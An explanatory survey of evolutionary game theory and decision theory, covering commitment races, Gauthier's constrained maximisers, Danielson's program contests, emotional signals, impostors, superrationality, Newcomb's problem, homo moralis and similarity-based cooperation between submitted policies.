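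Suppose two players divide a prize worth 4 and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Fair players always demand 2. Flexible players take whatever a rigid opponent leaves and split equally with each other, so both types earn 2. A rare greedy player who always demands 3 gets 3 from flexible players but nothing from fair ones, whose refusal to adapt helps protect the population from greed. Greedy players can invade only if more than two-thirds of the population is flexible.

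Ellingsen found that flexible players survive in equilibrium if the size of the prize varies enough. An earlier version, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, observes that "flexibility attracts greediness", so bargaining then sometimes ends in conflict.

People in experiments also benefit from looking rigid, and some act on it. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested a theory in which a few obstinate bargainers give everyone else a reason to build a reputation for obstinacy. Some participants imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters introduced, and others gave in immediately to obstinate demands. Their behaviour matched the theory's general pattern but differed from several of its numerical predictions.

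A threat can survive even without a binding commitment if opponents test it too rarely. *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (Weibull, 1998) describes a game between a monopolist and a firm that might enter its market. If the firm stays out, it gets 1 and the monopolist gets 4. If it enters, both get 2 when the monopolist yields and 0 when the monopolist fights. Once the firm has entered, the monopolist does better by yielding, so a sophisticated firm would enter, expecting the monopolist to yield.

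In a population that learns from experience, firms do worse by entering than by staying out as long as more than half of monopolists fight. Monopolists who fight lose out only when a firm enters, so they have less reason to change as entry becomes rarer. Under the replicator dynamics, if 80% of monopolists fight and 10% of firms enter at the start, entry dies out while about 73% of monopolists are still prepared to fight. If half the firms enter at the start, the monopolists learn to yield before the firms learn to stay out.

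### Commitment races

If best-responders yield to players who have already committed, everyone has a reason to commit first. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies this incentive by letting players choose which of two periods to move in. Suppose that in the hawk-dove game each player can commit to claiming in the first period or wait to see what the other does. If only one commits, that player gets 4 and the other 0. If both commit, they fight and each get −1. If both wait, they play the random equilibrium and average 2/3 each.

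Waiting and committing now form a new game of chicken. It has equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits, but each would rather be the one who commits. If they can't settle who goes first, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 10/13. The equation and the average payoff of 2/13 are the same as for the population of hawks and best-responders. The opportunity to commit first therefore leaves both players worse off than if neither could commit.

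The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) for agents that choose solely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents don't care whether their options result from someone's malicious behaviour in the past. Kokotajlo argues that they want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He suggests that people may be creating such a situation by building AI systems that can modify themselves.

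Players in a race may also avoid learning about each other. If Ann investigates Ben and finds that he has already bound himself to claim, she will yield. She might do better to bind herself before looking and rely on Ben to find out. If Ben reasons the same way, both will be bound before either has learned anything, and they will fight.

One proposed solution is to refuse to yield to anyone who committed in order to exploit a player's willingness to yield. Suppose Ann is known to claim against such opponents but otherwise best-responds. If Ben knows this before he commits, he can expect −1 from committing and 2/3 from leaving his choice open, so he doesn't commit and Ann never has to fight him. If Ben cannot tell who will resist, he is better off not committing only if he believes that more than two-thirds of his possible opponents will resist.

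If Ann refuses to yield, she gets −1 instead of 0 against each opponent who can't be deterred, perhaps because they always claim or because they committed before they could learn about her policy. She gets 2/3 instead of 0 against each opponent her policy deters. Refusing is therefore better than yielding only if she meets more than three deterrable opponents for every two who can't be deterred.

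Even when resistance benefits a population, each member may do better by leaving it to others. In a population that mixes resisters with best-responders who yield, a rare rigid hawk gets −1 from resisters and 4 from those who yield, so it can invade only if more than a third of the population yields. But resisters lose 1 in each fight with a hawk, while those who yield lose nothing. The resisters' share can therefore fall until hawks can invade.

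Ann and Ben may also disagree about what is fair, in which case each may regard the other's commitment as exploitation and refuse to yield. A milder policy than always refusing an excessive demand is to accept it with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose Ann considers an equal split of a prize worth 4 to be fair, Ben demands 3, and both get nothing if she refuses. If she accepts 65% of the time, Ben averages 1.95, slightly less than the 2 he would get by asking for half. If he demands 3 anyway, Ann averages 0.65, which is 0.35 less than if she always accepted. Always refusing would cost her 1.

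With this policy, a small disagreement causes only a small loss. If Ben demanded 2.1, Ann could accept 95% of the time, and he would still get slightly less than 2 on average. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally made the stronger argument that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

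## Cooperating only with recognised cooperators

A rigid hawk acts the same way against every opponent, but an agent can instead commit to a rule that depends on the opponent, such as cooperating with others who follow the same rule and defecting against everyone else. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational agents with purely selfish aims would choose to become agents of this kind, and that morality consists of the constraints they would accept.

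Gauthier compared straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the higher payoff, so it always defects in the donation game. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects the other player to do the same, and otherwise defects. If Ann helps Ben when his corn ripens first, a constrained Ben will repay her the next day, but a straightforward Ben will not. Ann will therefore help him if she can see that he is constrained, and both end up with 2. Someone who repays a favour only to protect their reputation does not count as constrained, because repaying then gives them the higher payoff.

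If everyone's type is visible, constrained maximisers get 2 from each other and 0 from straightforward maximisers, who get 0 from everybody. Constraint is then the better strategy however rare it is. If types are completely hidden, both types receive the same amount of cooperation, but only constrained maximisers ever give anything up to cooperate, so straightforward maximisers do better. Gauthier thought real people fall somewhere in between, and called them translucent.

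### How readable the agents have to be

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population whose members meet at random. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one.

- A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r and then gets 2 with probability p. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r and then loses 1 with probability q. Its average payoff is 2rp − (1 − r)q.
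- A straightforward maximiser gets 3 when it meets a constrained one and fools it, and otherwise gets 0. Its average payoff is 3rq.

Constraint therefore pays when 2rp − (1 − r)q > 3rq. Adding (1 − r)q to both sides gives 2rp > q(1 + 2r), and dividing by 2rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

| Constrained share of the population | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51 |
| 10% | 6 |
| one sixth | 4 |
| half | 2 |
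| nearly everyone | about 1.5 |

If p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the tipping share of constrained maximisers is one sixth, at which both types earn 0.1. When constrained maximisers make up half the population, they earn 0.7 and straightforward maximisers earn 0.3, so constrained maximisers spread until they make up the whole population. When they make up a tenth, they earn −0.02 and straightforward maximisers earn 0.06, so they die out. With these values of p and q, a very small group of constrained maximisers can still spread if more than one in nine of their meetings are with each other.

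The condition stays the same if two constrained maximisers judge each other separately, so that one may cooperate while the other defects. If each cooperates with probability p, each gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is again 2p.

Gauthier's argument for choosing constraint treats other people's dispositions as fixed. The philosopher Howard Sobel objected in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* that other people may change their dispositions in response to Ann's, in which case she can't choose hers by comparing payoffs in a fixed population. He also denied that Gauthier had shown constraint to be better for all transparent agents, since straightforward maximising can be better for someone with certain beliefs and values.

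One of Sobel's examples is a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if all defect. Two constrained players cooperate although they know that the third, a straightforward maximiser, will defect, and each of the two gets 3. If one of these two became straightforward and defected, the other would get only 1 by continuing to cooperate, so he would defect too, and both would drop to 2. The two are therefore better off constrained, while the third does better by taking advantage of them. The example also counts against Gauthier's claim that cooperation is bound to fail unless it excludes straightforward maximisers.

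### Deciding what to do together

In Gauthier's full account, a constrained maximiser joins a joint plan only if the plan is roughly fair and she expects to get more from it than she would if everyone acted separately. Gauthier compared plans by how much of their greatest possible gain each person gives up, and chose the plan in which the largest such concession is smallest.

Suppose Ann's help is worth 3 to Ben, his help is worth 5 to her, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1. If they always help each other, she gets 4 and he gets 2. If neither can be left worse off than with no agreement, the most she could get is 4.67 and the most he could get is 2.8. Under Gauthier's rule, Ann always helps and Ben helps 90% of the time. She then gets 3.5 and he gets 2.1, which is three-quarters of the maximum for each.

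Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other may still not cooperate. The philosopher Richmond Campbell pointed out that if each is disposed to cooperate provided the other will, that doesn't determine whether either will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rule, so they face the same problem of trust as two hunters in the stag hunt.

Sobel argued that coordination problems can leave constrained maximisers unable to decide, especially if they are transparent to each other. Suppose two farmers can save a crop only by working in the same field, and the north field is exactly as fair and profitable a choice as the south one. Each farmer will join a plan if the other is going to, and each can see that the other is still waiting. They could solve the problem by talking first and keeping only to explicit agreements, but then they couldn't cooperate with anyone they had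 no chance to talk to.

Optimism can also prevent cooperation. In the hawk-dove game, suppose each player expects the other to yield 80% of the time if they act separately. Each then expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 3 from claiming, but only 2 from agreeing to share. Neither has a reason to share under Gauthier's rule, so both claim and get −1.

### Whether keeping the bargain is rational

Even if it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, it may not be rational to act like one when the time comes. Suppose someone pays Ann $1,000 to take a pill that will make her give away $10 the next time she hears a bell. She gains by taking the pill, but this doesn't show that giving away the $10 is rational. Similarly, once Ann has helped Ben, he is 1 better off if he doesn't repay her, whatever he gained earlier from being the sort of person who would.

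Gauthier answered that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts it leads to are also rational. Sobel rejected this link. A person might be certain that only people who don't want wealth ever become wealthy. Wanting wealth would then make them poorer, but Sobel thought the desire could still be rational, because whether an attitude is rational is a separate question from whether having it is beneficial.

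Another difficulty is that, in Gauthier's morality, people are supposed to keep to terms they would have accepted in a bargain that never took place. If Ann had never been offered the pill, the fact that she would have taken it would give her no reason to give away $10. Gauthier replied that following such terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association, but that may not matter to someone who cares only about their own payoff. In a later essay, "Twenty-Five On", he stopped describing cooperation as constrained maximisation, though he still held that taking less than the maximum needn't be irrational.

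This dispute does not affect the replicator dynamics, which depend only on payoffs. It does matter for agents that can reconsider, because if they conclude that repaying is irrational, they may stop. Constraint will last only if something holds an agent to its rule when breaking it would benefit the agent.

### Danielson's computer contests

*Artificial Morality* (Danielson, 1992) describes contests between computer programs, which follow their rules without needing a further reason to. Programs that followed moral constraints did better than amoral competitors in games including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The programs could find out how an opponent would respond before they moved, by methods related to reading the opponent's code.

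Danielson distinguished two kinds of constrained program. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with programs that will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects. It therefore defects on unconditional cooperators, which would cooperate with it anyway. In the donation game, the payoffs to the program named on the left are as follows.

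| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Against defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The reciprocal cooperator's entire lead comes from exploiting unconditional cooperators, so it loses that lead when they disappear. Gauthier's constrained maximiser resembles the conditional cooperator and does not exploit unconditional cooperators. Yet he argues for constraint on the grounds that other people require it before they will cooperate, which gives no reason to show constraint towards people who cooperate unconditionally.

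Exploiting unconditional cooperators can also protect a population from defectors. Among conditional cooperators, an unconditional cooperator earns 2 like everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. If they exceed two-thirds of the population, a rare defector earns more than 2 on average and can invade. Among reciprocal cooperators, an unconditional cooperator earns −1 and dies out, so defectors have no one to exploit.

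Strategies that do well against selfish opponents may still eliminate one another. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, examined a conjecture by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan that many strategies based on reciprocity can survive under evolution, but that fewer would if they had to compete with each other.

Conditional rules are harder to sustain in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, because refusing to cooperate with a defector raises an agent's payoff by 1, while refusing to yield to a hawk lowers it. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, simulated conditional and reciprocal cooperators in both games, using the prisoner's dilemma to represent contracts.

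### Emotions as signals of character

Because people can't inspect each other's programs, they can look to each other's faces for signs of who will cooperate. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions hold people to their commitments and also show others who has those emotions. Someone who blushes when lying will sometimes be embarrassed, but benefits when others are deciding whom to trust. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop a person from cheating when it would benefit them, and anger can drive them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

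In Frank's model, each person gives off a signal, such as a facial expression or a way of speaking. Cooperators' signals tend to differ from defectors', but the two groups' signals may overlap. Defectors would take over if the signals were identical. If anyone could tell the types apart without effort, cooperators would deal only with each other and defectors would die out.

Frank predicted that cooperators and defectors would continue to coexist because checking a partner takes effort. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* also addresses why honest and dishonest people coexist. When nearly everyone is honest, cooperators stop checking and defectors prosper. As defectors spread, checking becomes worthwhile again and defectors lose their victims. If checking lowers a cooperator's payoff in the donation game by 0.5 and always leads to an honest partner, the population settles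 at five-sixths cooperators. At that point, a cooperator earns 1.5 whether they trust a random partner or check first.

People seem able to predict, to some extent, whether others will cooperate. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, participants talked for about half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies, reanalysed the data from all known replications, and confirmed the result.

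But being better than chance may not be enough. If constrained maximisers recognised each other 60% of the time and were fooled 40% of the time, p/q would be 1.5, and constraint would not be advantageous at any share below 100%. The experiments show that the information exists, but their main result doesn't establish that it is accurate enough to sustain cooperation.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) also argues that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games such as the stag hunt, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose Ann would feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing 2. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth only 1 to her, less than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation. Like a hunter in the stag hunt, she now wants to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. But the material payoffs, which determine how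 types spread, are still those of the donation game, so a partner who feels no guilt can gain 3 by defecting when she cooperates.

### Impostors

Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, notes that Frank's model allows only cooperators with one mark and defectors with another. It leaves out defectors who have the cooperators' mark. Biologists call a visible mark a "green beard" if it goes with a tendency to help others who have it, and they call an impostor who has the mark but doesn't help a "falsebeard". Once falsebeards are possible, they invade and drive the cooperators to extinction.

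Koliofotis defends Frank's wider theory by arguing that one emotion causes both the expression and the behaviour. If sympathy makes people cooperate and also shows on their faces, a mutation that removes the sympathy also removes the expression. On this account, a signal can be reliable even if it takes few resources to produce, because nobody can produce it without the underlying emotion. Koliofotis responds to the objection that separate mechanisms might control the expression and the behaviour by arguing that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the two probably share parts. The defence weakens to the extent that people can show sympathy without feeling it.

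The economist Arthur Robson, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), showed that a new signal can bring about cooperation and that impostors can undo it. Newcomers recognise each other by a signal, the secret handshake, which does not lower their payoff. In a stag hunt where everyone hunts hare, newcomers hunt hare with the residents and get 3, as the residents do, but they hunt stag with each other and get 4. They therefore spread whatever their initial share of the population. An impostor who gave the handshake and then hunted hare would get only 3 from them instead of 4, so the improvement lasts in this game.

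In the donation game, the improvement is only temporary. Newcomers cooperate with each other and defect on the residents, so they earn 2 from each other while residents earn nothing. But an impostor who gives the handshake and then defects earns 3 from each newcomer, so impostors replace the newcomers. Once everyone gives the handshake and defects, cooperation can return only with a signal that the population isn't already using.

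In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya studied a handshake that lowers the payoff of any player who gives it. If the reduction is 0.1, handshakers must exceed 5% of the population before they earn more than ordinary defectors. Impostors, who give the handshake and then defect, also lose 0.1. Once they have replaced the handshakers, each impostor earns −0.1, so defectors who don't give the handshake earn more and return. Handshakers can then spread again, which can produce a cycle.

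Players who meet repeatedly can use their opening moves as a handshake to recognise each other. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a population of fixed size, where successful players are copied more often. Some strategies developed handshakes without being designed to. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, while the best invaders were trained only to maximise their total payoff.

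### When deception and detection evolve together

If impostors become better at deceiving, cooperators may become better at detecting them. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled both abilities as a single trait, cunning, which takes more resources at higher levels. Each agent also has preferences, which can differ from its material payoffs. When two agents with different levels of cunning meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it intends to do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

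Heller and Mohlin found that in games like the donation game, only mutual cooperation can be stable. It is stable when the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than what they call the effective cost of deception. For each level of cunning above the lowest, they divide the resources it requires by its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level. The effective cost is the smallest of these ratios.

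In the donation game, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 1. Suppose the only practical higher level deceives the lowest level half the time. If an agent's use of the higher level lowers its payoff by 0.6, the effective cost is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so cooperation is stable. A deceiver among cooperators would average 2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, while the cooperators average 2. If the higher level lowers the payoff by only 0.3, the effective cost is 0.6, and a deceiver would average 2.2 and invade.

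When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest level of cunning, because the gains from greater cunning wouldn't justify the effort. Their preferences lead them to cooperate with other cooperators and to defect against anyone they can see will defect, much as Gauthier's constrained maximisers do. When deception takes too little effort, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population may then cycle endlessly between naive cooperators and mixtures of more and less cunning agents who cooperate less.

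In other games, different levels of cunning can coexist in a stable population. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, suppose that reaching a second level of cunning lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but lets it deceive and beat first-level agents every time. A population with 10% of its agents at the first level and 90% at the second can be stable, with everyone earning −0.9. They would average 0 if nobody had any cunning. In the hawk-dove game, stable mixtures can also arise if preferences depend on the opponent's type. Each type cooperates only with its own kind and exploits less cunning types, but its gains are offset by the payoff it gives up to be more cunning.

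Stable cooperation depends on agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly whenever nobody is deceived. If there is any chance that they learn nothing about them instead, Heller and Mohlin find that games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable population, however great the drawbacks of deception. Gauthier's condition allows cooperation to survive imperfect recognition because it compares only two types, with fixed chances of being recognised. At p = 0.8, even a population almost entirely of constrained maximisers is vulnerable to any straightforward maximiser who can fool them more than 53% of the time.

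## Reasoning that similar agents will choose alike

Constrained maximisers cooperate only with players they recognise as likely to cooperate. Some writers argue that two strangers who can't observe each other's type still have a reason to cooperate if each expects the other to reason the same way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), called players who think like this superrational. He compared them to two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 and both get 39, although neither influences the other. On this view, if reasoning alone settles what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same move, so they should cooperate, because each does better when all cooperate than when all defect. The argument requires superrational players to know that the others are superrational too, that the others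 know this about them, and so on.

Hofstadter asked twenty friends to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each.

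Even some of the cooperators weren't superrational. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. One of the defectors felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then defected because it paid more against such a group. He had used his own inclinations to predict the others' choices, but he didn't treat his final decision as evidence about theirs.

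Hofstadter also described a game in which thinking about similar players can do harm. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if each of the other 19 has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. A player with a slight doubt may infer that the others share it, and so doubt more, until pushing seems the only safe choice. Hofstadter suspected that slower thinkers would be more likely to hold back and collect the larger prize.

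### Three theories of choice

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of reasoning through Newcomb's problem. Ann can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

Under causal decision theory, she holds fixed whatever her choice can't affect. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, she treats her choice as evidence of what the closed box contains. If she takes only that box, it almost certainly contains $1 million, so she should leave the other one.

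Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) advises agents to treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that such an agent's model of cause and effect includes its own decision procedure and everything that depends on that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, that includes the prediction.

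The evidential and functional theories disagree when a correlation doesn't arise from how anyone decides. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. On the usual reading of evidential decision theory, Ann shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the gene. Under functional decision theory, she can smoke if she enjoys it, since her genes don't depend on her decision procedure.

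In the donation game, suppose Ann thinks that her partner will make the same choice as she does with probability m. On the evidential calculation, she expects

- from cooperating: 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1
- from defecting: 3(1 − m).

She should therefore cooperate if m is greater than 2/3. A functional reasoner would do the same if the match arises because both players use similar procedures. A causal reasoner defects whatever m is, even against an exact double. Leslie (1991) objected that someone with a true double can "quasi-cause" what the double does, and that this is just as effective as causing it.

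### Choosing well and spreading

Suppose that a share x of a large population is superrational and the rest are causal best-responders. Everyone plays the donation game with an anonymous partner drawn at random. If the superrational players all cooperate, each receives 3 with probability x and always gives up 1, for an average of 3x − 1. If they all defect, they get 0, so cooperating is better for them when x is greater than 1/3. The best-responders defect, and they average 3x when the superrational players cooperate.

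When 60% of players are superrational, they earn 0.8 and the best-responders earn 1.8. With a base fitness of 2, the superrational share falls to about 27% in four generations. If the remaining superrational players know their share, x, they stop cooperating, because the payoff from cooperating, 3x − 1, is now negative. Everyone then earns 0 and the shares stop changing. If they didn't know their share and kept cooperating, they would die out.

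When superrational players made up 60% of the population, they did better by cooperating, earning 0.8 instead of the 0 they would have earned if they had all defected. But their cooperation helped the best-responders as much as it helped them, and only the superrational players gave up anything to cooperate. They therefore always earned 1 less than the best-responders, and their share of the population fell.

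The order reverses if players can see each other's type. Like perfectly recognisable constrained maximisers, superrational players then earn 2x while best-responders earn 0, so the superrational players spread however rare they are at first.

### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperators can also do well without recognising anyone if they happen to meet each other often enough. Biologists and economists call this assortment. It can arise because relatives live near each other, people copy their neighbours, or people with similar habits go to the same places.

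Let P(C | C) be the chance that a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator, and P(C | D) the chance that a defector's partner is a cooperator. Cooperators average 3P(C | C) − 1 and defectors average 3P(C | D), so cooperation spreads when

P(C | C) − P(C | D) > 1/3.

Under random matching, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so the difference between their chances, R, is zero and cooperation declines. If each player instead meets its own type in 40% of its encounters and a random partner in the rest, R is 0.4 and cooperators take over from any starting share.

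In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2002) derived the general condition that R times the benefit to the recipient must exceed what the helper gives up. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. If siblings share a rare cooperative trait half the time, R is 1/2, which is enough to meet the condition in the donation game, but half-siblings share it only a quarter of the time, and an R of 1/4 is too low.

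In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms pointed out that the calculation has the same form as evidential decision theory. Under random pairing, a type's average payoff is weighted by how common each kind of partner is in the population, and these weights are the same for every type. With assortment, the weights are the probabilities of meeting each kind of partner given one's own type. Richard Jeffrey had used conditional probabilities of this kind in *The Logic of Decision*, the founding work of evidential decision theory.

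The two formulas match whether or not any organism reasons about evidence. If R is above 1/3, an agent that always cooperates does as well as a superrational one, and both outgrow causal best-responders, which treat their partner's action as fixed and defect. A best-responder can therefore lose to a naive cooperator simply because each tends to meet its own kind.

### Homo moralis

In the models so far, each type has a rule for one game. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would evolve if people inherited those instead and used them to choose their actions. Let w(a, b) be the material payoff from action a when the partner takes action b. A person whom they call *homo moralis* chooses a to maximise

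u(a, b) = (1 − k) w(a, b) + k w(a, a),

where k, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the person's own payoff. The second is what they would get if the partner acted in the same way, so it measures how good the action would be if everyone took it. At k = 0 this person is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of textbooks. In the donation game, cooperating changes u by −(1 − k) + 2k = 3k − 1 whatever the partner does, so *homo moralis* cooperates when k is above 1/3.

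Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favours the degree of morality that equals the assortment R among rare newcomers. Suppose that residents all take action b and a few newcomers take action a. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability R, so its average payoff is (1 − R) w(a, b) + R w(a, a). *Homo moralis* with degree of morality k = R maximises this same quantity. If the residents already have these preferences, newcomers can't get a higher average payoff by taking a different action.

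The theorem assumes that people can't see each other's preferences but know how common each type is. Under these assumptions, *Homo moralis* with k = R resists invasion by every type that would act differently when rare, as long as there is only one best reply to the way its members act. If newcomers can have any preferences, some can invade a population that always settles on an action *Homo moralis* with k = R would not choose.

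The theorem does not rule out other types that behave the same way. At R = 0.2, *homo moralis* and *homo oeconomicus* both defect in the donation game, so selection can't separate them there. Selection can separate them in a game where players choose how much to contribute. Suppose each unit contributed by either player gives both players 1, and contributing c units lowers the contributor's payoff by c²/2. Selfish players contribute 1 unit each and earn 1.5. At R = 0.2, a rare newcomer who contributes 1.2 earns 1.52 and spreads.

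In some games, intermediate degrees of morality lead to partial cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. In this game, *homo moralis* always defects if its degree of morality, k, is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if k is at least 2/3. At k = 1/2, each player cooperates with probability 2/3.

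This kind of morality differs from altruism. If everyone is hunting hare in the stag hunt, an altruist who cares about a partner's payoff as much as their own still hunts hare, because hunting stag alone gives the partner nothing extra. *Homo moralis* compares 3 from hare with 4k from stag, and switches to stag if k is above 3/4. Rare stag hunters would also do better than the hare-hunting residents if assortment were above 3/4.

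*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) uses the theorem to predict that if business partners are more alike than people who trade in a market, they should also show a higher degree of morality. Assortment needn't be fixed in advance. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), people choose whom to interact with, and the preferences that prevail lead them to seek out their own kind and act efficiently together. When types are hidden, only a strong preference for one's own kind is enough to produce this result.

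Visible preferences can also spread by influencing how partners act, as a rigid hawk influences its opponents. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example of two people fishing in the same lake. Two players who care only about their own catch each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful newcomer, who also wants the other player to do badly, puts in about 4.52. The other player sees this and cuts back to about 3.87, and the newcomer earns slightly more than 16. Selfish players can therefore lose to spiteful ones even when matching is random.

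### Newcomb's problem in a population

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, turned Newcomb's problem into an evolutionary game between people and predictors who can see each person's type. One type accounts for its own predictability and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. They found that evolution favours the one-box type, and that this involves no unusual form of causation, because a person's type causes both the prediction and the later choice.

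One-boxers can earn more on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With the usual prizes, if it identifies each type correctly with probability a, one-boxers average a × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers earn more when a is above 50.05%. If the predictor knew only how common each type was, the closed box would hold the same amount on average for both types, and two-boxers would average $1,000 more.

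Agents may also learn to take one box by trial and error. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a learner that faces a series of similar problems and repeats the choices that were followed by high rewards. Such a learner ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends. If it tries both options against a reliable predictor, it finds that $1 million usually follows taking one box and $1,000 usually follows taking both.

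Causal decision theorists can accept all of these results. They reply, much as Sobel did to Gauthier, that such environments reward people for having a certain disposition, and that this reward doesn't make the resulting act rational. One-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes to choose from.

A causal reasoner who could change her disposition before the predictor examined her would have good reason to do so, but she could still regard the later act of taking only one box as irrational. Her opponents answer that she is comparing herself with a person who takes both boxes and finds the million, and that such a person hardly ever exists. The population models can't settle this dispute about rationality, but they show that agents who follow the causal theorist's advice become more common when types are hidden and matching is random, and less common when others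 can detect an agent's type or when agents meet their own type often enough.

### Seeing only a similarity score

The dispute matters less to someone who designs an agent, because the design does affect how others treat it. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied games in which each owner submits a policy to play on their behalf. The only information the policies get about each other is a number that indicates how different they are.

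In one of their examples, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs are those of the donation game plus 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the policies always cooperate and each gets 2 in the donation game.

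Suppose Ann lowers her threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.2, so her policy cooperates 60% of the time. But the same gap makes Ben's policy cooperate only 80% of the time. Ann's average payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8, which is less than she got before the change. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium, even though a single round of the donation game has no cooperative equilibrium. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, with less cooperation, and so is always defecting.

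Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, owners can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a hostile opponent could hold them to. Some of these outcomes favor one owner over the other. But if the game is symmetric, the effects of the actions add up, and the measure of difference meets some natural conditions, the best equilibrium gives both owners the same payoff.

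Learning such policies is harder than showing that they exist. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which the two networks took turns adjusting to do better against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting. The researchers then tried training each network beforehand to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. This made the networks cooperate almost fully at first, but they partly unlearned this cooperation as they adapted to each other. Of 28 such runs, 26 reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.8, where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection −5.

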